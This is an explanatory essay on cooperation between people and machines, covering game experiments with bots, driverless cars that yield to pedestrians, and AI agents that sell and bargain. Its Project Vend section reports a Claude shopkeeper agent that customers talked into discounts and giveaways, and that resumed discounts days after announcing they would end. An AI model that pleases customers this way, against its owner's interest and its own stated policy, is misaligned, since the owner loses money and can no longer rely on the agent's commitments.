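When a machine cooperates with one person, that person alone decides whether to cooperate in return. In a group, the machine's contributions benefit everyone, including members who contribute nothing. Other members may copy the machine's generosity, as others copy the unconditional helpers in the model by Booker and colleagues. The machine may also contribute what the other members would otherwise have had to give, so that they can safely give less.

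### The collective-risk dilemma

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must reach a contribution target or risk losing everything. Researchers use it to model problems such as climate change, where people pay now to avoid a shared loss later. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120 units, the players kept their remaining units. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose them.

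Each player keeps 20 if all six give 20, but can expect only 4 if nobody gives anything. A player does best, though, if the others reach the target without her contribution. Suppose she chooses last and knows what the other five have given.

| Given by the other five | She must add | She keeps if she adds it | Expected if she gives nothing, 90% risk | Expected if she gives nothing, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
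| 80 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 28 |
| 110 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 28 |
| 120 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

She is better off on average making up the shortfall if it is less than 40 units times the probability of loss. That limit is 36 units at 90% risk and 12 at 30%.

Now suppose some of the other five are machines programmed to give more. Their extra giving can replace her contribution or make it worthwhile, depending on the risk. At 90% risk, she would have added the last 20 units to the others' 100. If the machines raise the others' total to 120, she keeps those 20 units, but the group would have succeeded anyway. At 30% risk, she would have let a group with 100 units fail. If the machines raise the total to 110, she does better by adding the last 10.

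### Compensation in mixed groups

In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) modelled what people might learn to do in groups like these. Their game has one round and six players, at least three of whom must contribute a tenth of their money to remove the risk. Some players are machines that contribute with a fixed probability. The others represent people and tend to copy whoever earns more, as in the model by Booker and colleagues.

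When the risk was high, the simulated people contributed if the machines seldom did, but largely stopped if the machines contributed reliably. Groups of three people and three machines show why. In the model's equations, the machines in a group either all contribute, which is enough to reach the target, or all hold back. A person's contribution therefore matters only if the machines hold back and both other people contribute. If the machines contribute 90% of the time and the risk of loss is 90%, her contribution prevents a loss at most 9% of the time, but it always costs her 10% of her money.

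In groups of four machines and two people, a person's contribution never affects whether the group reaches the target, because the machines can reach it alone and the two people can't. The simulated people in these groups contributed nothing.

Compensation can leave the whole group worse off. In some groups of three people and three machines, the machines were reliable enough for people to stop contributing, but not for the group to reach the target consistently. These groups failed more often than groups whose machines contributed less or more.

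Terrucha and colleagues also show that the effect of machines depends on whether they replace people or join them. At high risk, replacing people with cooperative machines tended to lower a group's chance of success. Adding machines to a group that could already reach the target didn't raise that chance, and sometimes lowered it. But machines always helped a group that was too small to reach the target alone. They also helped when the risk was low, since people then contributed little with or without machines.

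The simulated people respond only to earnings, so the model leaves out fairness and guilt. Its machines also can't respond to what people do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had already tested real people, mostly students in Brussels, with some agents that could respond to people's actions.

| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
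| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |
| Six agents that participants chose from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that participants customised | 8 | 87.5% |

The agents in the mixed groups came from successful groups of customised agents, and the experimenters hoped they would nudge people towards cooperation. People knew that agents were present, but not which players they were. The mixed groups succeeded about as often as the all-human ones. According to Terrucha and colleagues, people in the mixed groups earned more on average, which hints at compensation.

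The type of agent may also have mattered. An agent from a successful group isn't necessarily generous. Of all the customised agents, 41% gave more when the other players had given too little, and only about 10% gave more when the others had been generous. An agent that makes up the shortfall rewards people for giving too little, much as Buchanan's Samaritan does.

People also gave the agents too little credit, which makes it hard for machines to set an example. The agents contributed slightly more than the humans both in the mixed groups that failed and in those that succeeded. Yet 12 of 15 people in the failed groups, and 16 of 33 in the successful ones, thought the humans had contributed more.

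### Letting an agent decide

Groups did best when everyone delegated their decisions to an agent. Some participants chose one of five agents labelled only with letters, while others set the rules for when their agent would give and how much. All of them then watched the game and could not intervene. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person can't hold back halfway through or retaliate when she feels let down.

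The evidence for this is thin. In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 all-human groups, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The all-human groups also came from an earlier experiment. Most participants said they would rather make their own decisions next time, though this preference was weaker among those who had customised their agent. Delegation may also work less well when only one side does it, as in the research Petrova describes.

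### What other people think of kindness to a machine

People in a group can see how others treat a machine, which gives each of them a reason to treat it well even if they feel nothing for it. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) examined this motive in five online studies with 7,917 people, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*.

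In this game, a Helper decides whether to split her money equally with a Beneficiary who has none. If she keeps it all, a Punisher can give up a quarter of his money to destroy half of hers. A Trustor then learns what either the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The experimenters triple the amount, and the player chooses how much to return. Bots can take any role except the Trustor's.

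| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Share of money Trustors sent to a Helper who had shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of money Trustors sent to a Helper who hadn't | 14% | 27% |
| Extra trust a Punisher gained by punishing, in percentage points | 21 | 5 |

Trustors trusted a Helper who shared with a bot almost as much as one who shared with a human, but they were much more forgiving of a Helper who gave nothing to a bot. Sharing therefore raised trust in a human Helper by 54 points when the Beneficiary was human and by only 36 when it was a bot. Punishers also had less reason to defend a bot, since doing so hardly improved their own standing. Bots that shared with a human gained 45 points of trust, compared with 54 for humans who did the same.

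Makovi and colleagues suspected that people were unsure whether others thought people should share with bots. In another study, Trustors who believed that more people supported sharing distinguished more between Helpers who shared and those who didn't. Participants generally underestimated how many people supported sharing.

Correcting this mistake had mixed results. In one study, Trustors from the earlier experiment returned about a year later and learned that 93% of people thought Helpers should share. The trust that bots gained by sharing with humans rose from 44 to 55 points, but the trust that humans gained by sharing with bots didn't clearly change. In the next study, a random half of Trustors learned that a majority supported sharing. Among them, humans gained 46 points of trust by sharing with bots, compared with 37 among the other Trustors, but there was no clear effect on the trust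 that bots gained by sharing.

The analysis also left out people who didn't believe the message. Those who believed it may already have cared more about sharing, so even the randomised study may overstate the effect. The later paper *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) examines incentives as a more direct remedy.

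Reputation has a similar weakness in larger networks. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found that people were less generous when they knew bots were present, apparently because they didn't think bots deserved help the way humans do. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models an artificial agent that helps a population agree on who has a good reputation, but doesn't test this on people.

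*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation: Behaviour, Not Identity, Drives Cooperation in Mixed-Agent Groups* (2026) seems to contradict these findings. The results may differ because of who benefits from cooperation. In the game designed by Makovi and colleagues, a Helper can deny money to a bot without hurting anyone else, whereas somebody who gives less to a common fund hurts the other people in her group as well as the machine.

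### Machines that change who meets whom

A machine can also help a group cooperate by changing who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) compared this approach with plain generosity. People were placed in networks of 16 for 30 rounds. In each round, a person who cooperated paid 5 cents for each of her neighbours, and each neighbour received 10 cents. She had to make the same choice, to cooperate or defect, towards all her neighbours.

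A cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom also cooperate, receives 30 cents and pays 25. If she cuts her ties to the two defectors, she still receives 30 but pays only 15. A defector in her original position would earn 30, but would get nothing if the three cooperators cut their ties to him.

In most versions, the experimenters connected each person to one bot. Some bots only cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Others always cooperated and gave their human neighbour an extra chance to make or break a tie with another person.

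| Bots | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered ties to make or break at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered new ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered to cut ties to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only cooperated, or only played tit-for-tat, didn't slow the decline in cooperation much. This was a weak test of generosity, though, since people had about four human neighbours for every bot and didn't know any of them were bots. The bots that helped cut ties to defectors also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots.

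Part of the benefit came from having more chances to change neighbours, since even random offers kept cooperation steady. But the kind of offer also mattered a great deal, because introducing people to cooperators whether or not they had cooperated themselves gave defectors more people to exploit.

In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties also raised cooperation. It helped cooperators leave defectors, and introduced them to other cooperators only when they had no defecting neighbours left.

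### A planner that was kind to defectors

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained a program, the "social planner", to recommend ties. It learned which ties to recommend by trial and error in games with simulated people. The planner was given the whole network and everyone's latest choices, but it wasn't a player and gave nobody any money. The researchers then tested it on groups of 16 people, with the same payoffs as in the previous experiments. People could accept or refuse each recommendation.

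About 70% of people cooperated at the start. After 15 rounds, 77.7% cooperated with the trained planner, compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed and 57.0% with random recommendations. With a planner that separated defectors from cooperators, modelled on the work of Shirado and Christakis, 61.2% cooperated. That planner slowed the decline in cooperation but didn't produce the increase that Shirado and Christakis had found.

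The trained planner almost always recommended forming ties between cooperators and breaking ties between defectors. It often recommended connecting defectors to cooperators early in the game, but did so less often later. Defectors typically ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

This seems to conflict with the failure of the bots that introduced people to cooperators, but the trained planner also kept defectors' neighbourhoods small. That makes cooperation cheaper, because it costs 5 cents per neighbour each round. Shirado and Christakis had also found that people cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperated.

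McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner's behaviour. The rule recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round, rising to 72.2% by the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the planner. Planners that created many ties regardless of people's choices did not sustain cooperation.

Money can't fully explain the planner's success, because defectors on average never earned less than cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity may have led people to cooperate. But nobody had told participants how the planner chose its recommendations. If people knew that defecting would bring them cooperative neighbours, some might defect on purpose.

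A generous machine adds to what its neighbours earn, but doesn't change what they save by defecting. A machine that rearranges ties can make people lose partners when they defect, and it needn't give away anything of its own. A machine's generosity can even make it harder for people to reciprocate with each other. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, players had 30 units to share and mostly gave neighbours what they had received from them. Someone who received 20 units from each of two neighbours couldn't repay both. Bots that gave little made it easier for people to reciprocate.

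The power to rearrange ties is also easier to abuse, because it can cut a person off from others. McKee and colleagues let people refuse recommendations, but a platform that decides whose messages people see may not offer them that choice. McKee and colleagues also raise the question of who should control such a system.

Language models can now change relationships in subtler ways. *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 suggested messages to two people chatting before a Prisoner's Dilemma. One version based its suggestions on the user's own survey answers, and another on whether the two people belonged to the same group. The group-based version changed how people expressed themselves more than what they said.

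People may also choose a machine as a partner. They didn't favour the generous bots described earlier when the bots' identity was hidden, but Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* that people can come to prefer them. People who compete with such machines for partners may then have a reason to become more generous.

### From a bot to the next human

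Karpus and colleagues couldn't test whether exploiting machines makes people treat one another worse. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) looked for such effects in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants played in pairs, each with two partners in turn, so a bot could affect people who never played with it.

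Participants first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner labelled as a bot or a human. Under either label, the partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. The participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

People cooperated less with a supposed bot, and then also cooperated less with the real person they played next. In the second experiment, playing a supposed bot first multiplied the odds of cooperating with the next partner by 0.74, which would lower a 60% chance of cooperating to about 53%. The effect was larger in the first experiment, but people who had played a bot there were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was real. In the second experiment they were no more likely to doubt this, but they still cooperated less.

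These estimates compare people who had cooperated equally often with their first partner. Since the bot label reduced that cooperation, the estimates don't measure the label's whole effect. Harrell and Traeger also found that people felt less empathy for a partner they knew was a bot, which partly explained why they later cooperated less with a human.

People took advantage of bots that always cooperated, but afterwards they cooperated more with the next human than people whose first partner had chosen at random. Tit-for-tat increased later cooperation even more, and both strategies helped about as much when the first partner was a bot as when it was a supposed human. These results don't support the fear that kind machines in particular teach people to exploit each other. In the second experiment, where people met partners with different experiences, the benefit faded by about the third round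 after unconditional cooperation and the fifth after tit-for-tat.

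## Yielding vehicles and accommodating sales agents

In most of the experiments so far, people could exploit a machine at no risk to themselves. On a road, someone who wrongly expects a machine to give way may die, and a driverless car that does give way delays its passengers. In a shop run by a language model, customers who talk the price down cost the shop's owner money.

### The crosswalk as a game of Chicken

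Pedestrians usually wait for cars, even at crosswalks where the law gives them priority. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats the encounter as a game of Chicken. Each side would rather go first, but a collision is the worst outcome for both, and far worse for the pedestrian. She can't be sure the driver is sober or paying attention, so she yields.

Suppose a pedestrian gains G by going first and loses L if she is hit, and the car fails to stop with probability p. Stepping out is then worth (1 − p)G − pL and waiting is worth nothing, so she steps out if p is below G/(G + L). If L is a million times G, she steps out only if p is below about one in a million. Few human drivers can give her that assurance, but a driverless car with enough room to brake might. Even a very cautious pedestrian would then have reason to go first, just as confidence in a partner's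 cooperation made defecting the best response in the earlier Chicken calculation.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes how traffic could change if people could count on driverless cars to yield. In dense city centres, pedestrians would cross at will and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane, slowing cars enough that some travellers would switch to walking or cycling. Driverless cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. Planners could respond by fencing off pavements and cracking down on jaywalking, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

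Some of this would hardly be exploitation, because a pedestrian at a crosswalk would often be using her legal priority. Everyone on foot would benefit, although passengers would lose time.

The prediction also depends on cars stopping, which Waymo's driverless taxis don't always do, even though they crash less often than human drivers. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen of them driving past as he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk. A pedestrian who had seen that would have good reason to keep waiting.

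### What people say and do around driverless cars

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea eleven questions about how aggressively they would drive towards other vehicles. Drivers in both countries reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers. But few of them could have had much experience of driverless cars in 2020, and people don't always act as they say they would in surveys.

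There are also plenty of anecdotes. *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars* (Hsu, 2016) reported that Volvo planned to leave its test cars in London unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't pick on them. In 2019, Gizmodo quoted Uber's head of self-driving as saying people felt they could be more aggressive towards its cars because "we'll allow it". A driver quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* says she goes out of turn at stop signs when she sees a Waymo because she knows it will stop. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said cautious driving let other vehicles cut in.

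These people reason as the crosswalk model predicts, but we can't tell from anecdotes how common they are, because someone who treats a Waymo like any other car has no reason to post a video about it.

Observations of actual behaviour are more mixed. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) describes hostile behaviour towards apparently driverless cars in road studies, but gives examples rather than rates. Wang and colleagues cite road studies in which human drivers denied automated vehicles the right of way more often at junctions. These findings are closer to what the model predicts, though they concern drivers rather than pedestrians.

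Research on pedestrians suggests the opposite. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recordings of dangerous encounters in six American cities between pedestrians and either ordinary cars or a self-driving test car with visible sensors. They trained a separate model of pedestrian behaviour on each kind of encounter, then used the models to simulate many more. The simulated pedestrians gave way to self-driving cars more often than to ordinary cars.

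This difference is between simulated pedestrians, and the real encounters behind it were emergencies, in which nobody has time to work out whether a car is programmed to stop. People may also have been wary of an unfamiliar machine, and could become less so as they get used to it. The result still gives reason to doubt that pedestrians already treat driverless cars as harmless.

### More assertive cars, and their limits

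Waymo has made its cars less deferential. *It's Not Your Imagination* (SFist, June 2025) reported that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, and a Waymo product director confirmed that engineers were testing such behaviour. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes another director, Chris Ludwick, as saying the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". For example, they will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

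Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick gave a different reason for making them more assertive. He said overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the company couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. Waiting too long behind a parked truck is poor judgement, and correcting that would make sense even if nobody exploited the cars.

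Safety rules limit how assertive an operator can make its cars. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because of a defect that could make cars slow or stop for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then pass them. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began reviewing whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The defect may have been unrelated to the push for assertiveness, but the regulator's response shows how little leeway a company has when its cars fail to yield where the law requires it.

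The cars also stop for people in their way, even hostile ones. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who blocked and hit an occupied Waymo, which drove off only when he had stepped far enough away. Hoodline (2026) notes that the car was working as designed. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reports that two men kept a passenger from getting away by blocking the car while they asked for her number.

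A human driver might have edged forward or reversed. The car's software could have recognised the attack and still had no authority to push past the attacker. Unlike players in the laboratory games, the attackers could see who would suffer and attacked anyway, so a visible human beneficiary doesn't protect a machine from everyone.

A car can therefore be firmer with other cars, by taking its turn at a junction, but it still cannot threaten a pedestrian. Researchers have looked for threats it could safely make. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied how a player in a repeated game can punish another enough to deter bad behaviour while losing as little as possible itself.

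In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a vehicle that doesn't always yield. In their model, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point, and on each turn both choose to go slow or fast. As they get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down, but there is always some chance that it won't, which makes the threat of not yielding credible. People dislike a vehicle coming uncomfortably close, so that can be the pedestrian's penalty instead of a collision.

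Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of a real vehicle 20 times. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres a second, and the participants had to take small steps. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters. The experimenters kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close, so this share doesn't predict what would happen on a street.

The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best when it assumed that they regarded contact or near-contact as no worse than losing three seconds. Under the crosswalk formula, a pedestrian who regards it as equal to losing three seconds, and who would gain one second by going first, should keep going unless the vehicle has more than a 25% chance of not yielding. If she regarded it as equal to losing 100 seconds, the value used to program the vehicle, she should stop when that chance is about 1%.

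Participants probably gave so little weight to avoiding a collision because a human operator on board could stop the vehicle at any moment. The operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing him and would otherwise have been less aggressive. They were exploiting a guarantee that the vehicle wouldn't hit them, even though its software sometimes didn't give way.

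### Automatic braking and automatic steering

Safety systems can also change how two human drivers treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robotic cars over the internet. Pairs of drivers approached each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly, but a driver who left the road to let the other pass slowed by 75%. The best way to share the road was to take turns giving way.

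Some pairs drove manually. Others had automatic braking, which stopped a car once when it got close to an obstacle, or automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment. Both drivers knew which system each car had. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

To see how automatic steering changes the game, suppose a driver gains 10 points for a clear run, loses 4 for swerving by hand and loses 3 if the car swerves automatically.

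| Driver's choice | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 6 | 6 |
| Goes straight, driving manually | 0 | 10 |
| Goes straight, with automatic steering | 7 | 10 |

A driver in a manual car has to consider what the other driver will do, but with automatic steering, going straight is better whatever they do. In this example, drivers who took turns would still average 8, but a driver can get 7 every round without relying on anyone.

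| Condition | Rounds in which drivers took turns, no messages | Rounds in which drivers took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with manual cars, 48.6% with automatic braking and only 4.7% with automatic steering. Automatic braking gave each driver time to see what the other was doing, but one of them still had to decide to give way. Automatic braking alone didn't significantly increase turn-taking, which depended much more on the messages.

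Drivers with automatic steering approached faster and almost never swerved before the system warned them. When drivers could send messages, they sent at least one 42.3% of the time in manual cars and 15.3% of the time with automatic steering, often too late for the other driver to receive it.

The payoffs can't fully explain the drivers' behaviour. When cars had both systems, going straight at each other took more time than swerving by hand, so taking turns was again the best strategy. Drivers hardly ever took turns, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people no longer saw a joint problem to solve once the machine had removed the danger. The steering system followed a fixed rule, with no goodwill or poor judgement involved, and drivers who knew the rule stopped making concessions.

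When messages were available, drivers with automatic steering earned 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents in manual cars, and they earned more than even the manual drivers who took turns. But they lost practice in giving way, which could matter when the system is absent. In a further experiment, Shirado and colleagues switched the automatic steering off after five rounds, and drivers didn't start giving way significantly more often. With only 15 pairs in that condition, however, the experiment could easily have missed a partial recovery.

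*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 new pairs, compared real robotic cars with virtual ones. Drivers communicated and reciprocated more with real cars, but automatic steering outweighed this benefit. The collapse of reciprocity therefore isn't just due to people taking a game on a screen less seriously.

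### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The company's account, *Project Vend*, describes how the agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff, over a messaging service. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when almost every customer was staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

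Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, goodwill was one cause of the discounts. The agent had the authority to refuse them, since it set the prices itself. Other losses came from poor judgement. The agent priced some goods without finding out what they cost, and it didn't accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for about $15. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit, so goodwill can't explain that mistake.

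In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credit increased. A supervisor as inclined to please as the shopkeeper isn't much of a check. Anthropic found it more useful to make the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and money-losing weeks became rare.

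The customers were employees of an AI company who enjoyed testing the agent, and no human shopkeeper served the same people for comparison. The project is therefore good evidence that a helpful agent can be easy to exploit, but it doesn't show whether ordinary customers would push a machine harder than they would push a person.

### Bargaining with language models

Companies already let AI agents haggle with customers. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, a bargaining bot used by the fashion retailer ASOS, and an agent on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. In their own experiment at Osaka, people made lower opening offers to GPT-5.4 than to humans. The model neither gave in easily nor bargained ruthlessly.

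The two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player proposed in stages one and three, and the second in stage two. With each stage of delay, the first player's points kept 60% of their value and the second player's kept 40%. Working backwards shows how little a selfish second player should accept. In stage three, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 36 after two delays. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in stage two, also worth 36 after one delay. The 40 left for the second player would be worth only 16. An opening offer of just over 16 should therefore be enough.

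GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 in 253 of 260 games. People offered each other slightly more on average, though 40 looks generous compared with 16. Because people often reject low offers, an agent that cared only about its own points might also have offered 40, so the experiment can't show whether the offer came from goodwill or prudence.

The model also rejected 20 of the 117 offers below half that people made it in the version where nobody received its earnings. That rate of 17% was close to the 15% among people facing other people. Its counteroffers kept an average of 42 points for itself, worth about 17 after the delay. In all 20 cases, the share it requested was worth less after the delay than the share it had just rejected. A human who did this might be punishing unfairness, but in an agent negotiating for a company it could equally be poor judgement, because the company loses points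 and the model had no memory of earlier games.

Other studies that Fu and colleagues review also have mixed results. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI than from a human. In hypothetical consumer negotiations, however, Shen and Jin (2024) found that people's counteroffers stayed closer to the original offer when it came from an algorithm, because they thought an algorithm's offer was better informed. Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated with language models acting as suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between humans, but the models obtained higher prices when the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

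The Osaka model had clear rules and could only propose, accept or reject, while Anthropic's shopkeeper had to answer friendly appeals and could change any price. A company worried about exploitation could still let its agent talk with customers but limit its control over prices, for example by having it explain a discount policy it cannot change. A driverless car blocked by a pedestrian has the opposite constraint, because it has no authority to refuse to yield.

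## What the cooperative AI research agenda proposes for people and machines

Waymo and Anthropic each had to work out for themselves how firm a machine should be with the people it meets. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues had proposed that AI researchers study such problems together, as a field. They thought the field had concentrated on making single systems intelligent and had neglected "social intelligence", the ability of a group to solve its problems by cooperating. The field's best-known successes were in chess, Go and two-player poker, where players have nothing to gain by cooperating. They also found that 10–15% of machine-learning papers' references on multi-agent topics were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

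Dafoe and colleagues proposed a field that covers machines that can cooperate, tools that help people cooperate with one another (such as translation and reputation systems), and research on cooperation itself. Dealings between people and machines are one part of it. They call coordination between a person and the machine that works for her "vertical", and leave it mainly to alignment research. A "horizontal" problem arises between parties whose preferences all count, as when a driver meets somebody else's driverless car.

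Some cooperative AI researchers also warn that a machine that does well with other machines may do badly with people. Some self-driving cars coped with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inched forward at junctions to assert themselves. The researchers argue that designers need to allow for people's mental shortcuts, culture and expectations.

Dafoe and five co-authors made the argument to a wider scientific audience in a 2021 *Nature* comment subtitled "machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. They called for more work on cooperative games and social norms, together with psychologists, lawyers, anthropologists and others. In the 2020 paper, "common ground"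 means the background knowledge two parties must share to understand each other's messages. A machine's promise to cooperate is of little use to a person if the person has a different idea of what cooperating involves.

### Predicting whether a person will reciprocate

Dafoe and colleagues sort the skills of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Which of these helps depends on why people would otherwise defect. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes two reasons. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (temptation minus reward), and "fear" is what she loses by cooperating with a defector (punishment minus sucker payoff). Certainty that a machine will cooperate removes only the fear, so a capability has to address greed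 to improve cooperation further.

Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" to mean taking account of what actions will lead to and how others will behave. In one of their examples, two researchers are choosing what to work on. One has a favourite problem and would like the other to join him. She doesn't mind which problem they choose as long as they work on it together. If she knows his preference, they collaborate; otherwise she may pick the wrong problem, which leaves them both worse off. Better understanding is enough for them to cooperate here because neither is tempted to take advantage of the other.

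In Chicken, by contrast, a person who understands that the machine will give way can exploit this by not giving way herself. The machine's understanding of her could help. Suppose a negotiating program moves first in the Trust game on its owner's behalf. Like any first player, it should trust the person it is playing with only if r, the chance that she reciprocates, is above 3/7.

Its designers could easily get r wrong. If they based it on how Americans treated one another in the 2019 experiment, they would set it at 75% and expect about 53 points from trusting. But only 34% of Americans reciprocated when an AI had trusted them, so trusting them would earn an average of 24 points, less than the safe 30. In Japan the figure was 56%, so trusting would earn 39. These numbers come from games played for a dollar or two, and a company that applied them would be judging each customer by her country's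 average. Her own past conduct is a better guide, though if she knows the program is monitoring her, she can behave well until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Dafoe and colleagues suggest relying on costly signals in such cases, meaning actions that an insincere person would lose too much by imitating.

None of this requires the person to give anything up, but it does depend on the machine acting on what it learns. A machine with a welfare weight above 3/7 would hand the decision to somebody certain to take all 100 points rather than stop at 30 each, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't change its choice.

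### Offers, and what makes them binding

The second capability, communication, gets harder as interests diverge. Dafoe and colleagues note that saying "stag" is enough in a Stag Hunt, because a speaker who is believed does best by hunting stag. In Chicken, a driver who hears that the other means to go straight may pretend not to have heard. They say that no amount of communication would help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

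That is true of purely self-interested players, but Niszczota and colleagues found that talking first raised people's cooperation with language models even in a single round. A machine known to be benevolent can most usefully communicate a conditional offer, such as GPT-5.2's announcement that it would play tit-for-tat. The person only has to believe the offer and remains free to defect. But the offer addresses greed only if the machine can withdraw its cooperation later.

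Dafoe and colleagues also ask which rules machines should follow when they communicate. They suggest machines might have to declare that they are machines and commit to avoiding deception. The fair agents that Wang and colleagues tested would have broken the rule against deception about once in ten agreements.

Commitment, the third capability, is the ability to make promises and threats that others have reason to believe. A commitment device can be "soft", changing what a party gains from each option, or "hard", removing an option. A benevolent machine needs one because it may not want to carry out its own threat. With a welfare weight of 1, it gains 40 points on its own scale by being lenient in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a soft device would have to penalize leniency by more than 40 points. A hard device would remove the lenient option, for example through software that stops a sales agent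 from offering new credit to a customer who broke the last agreement.

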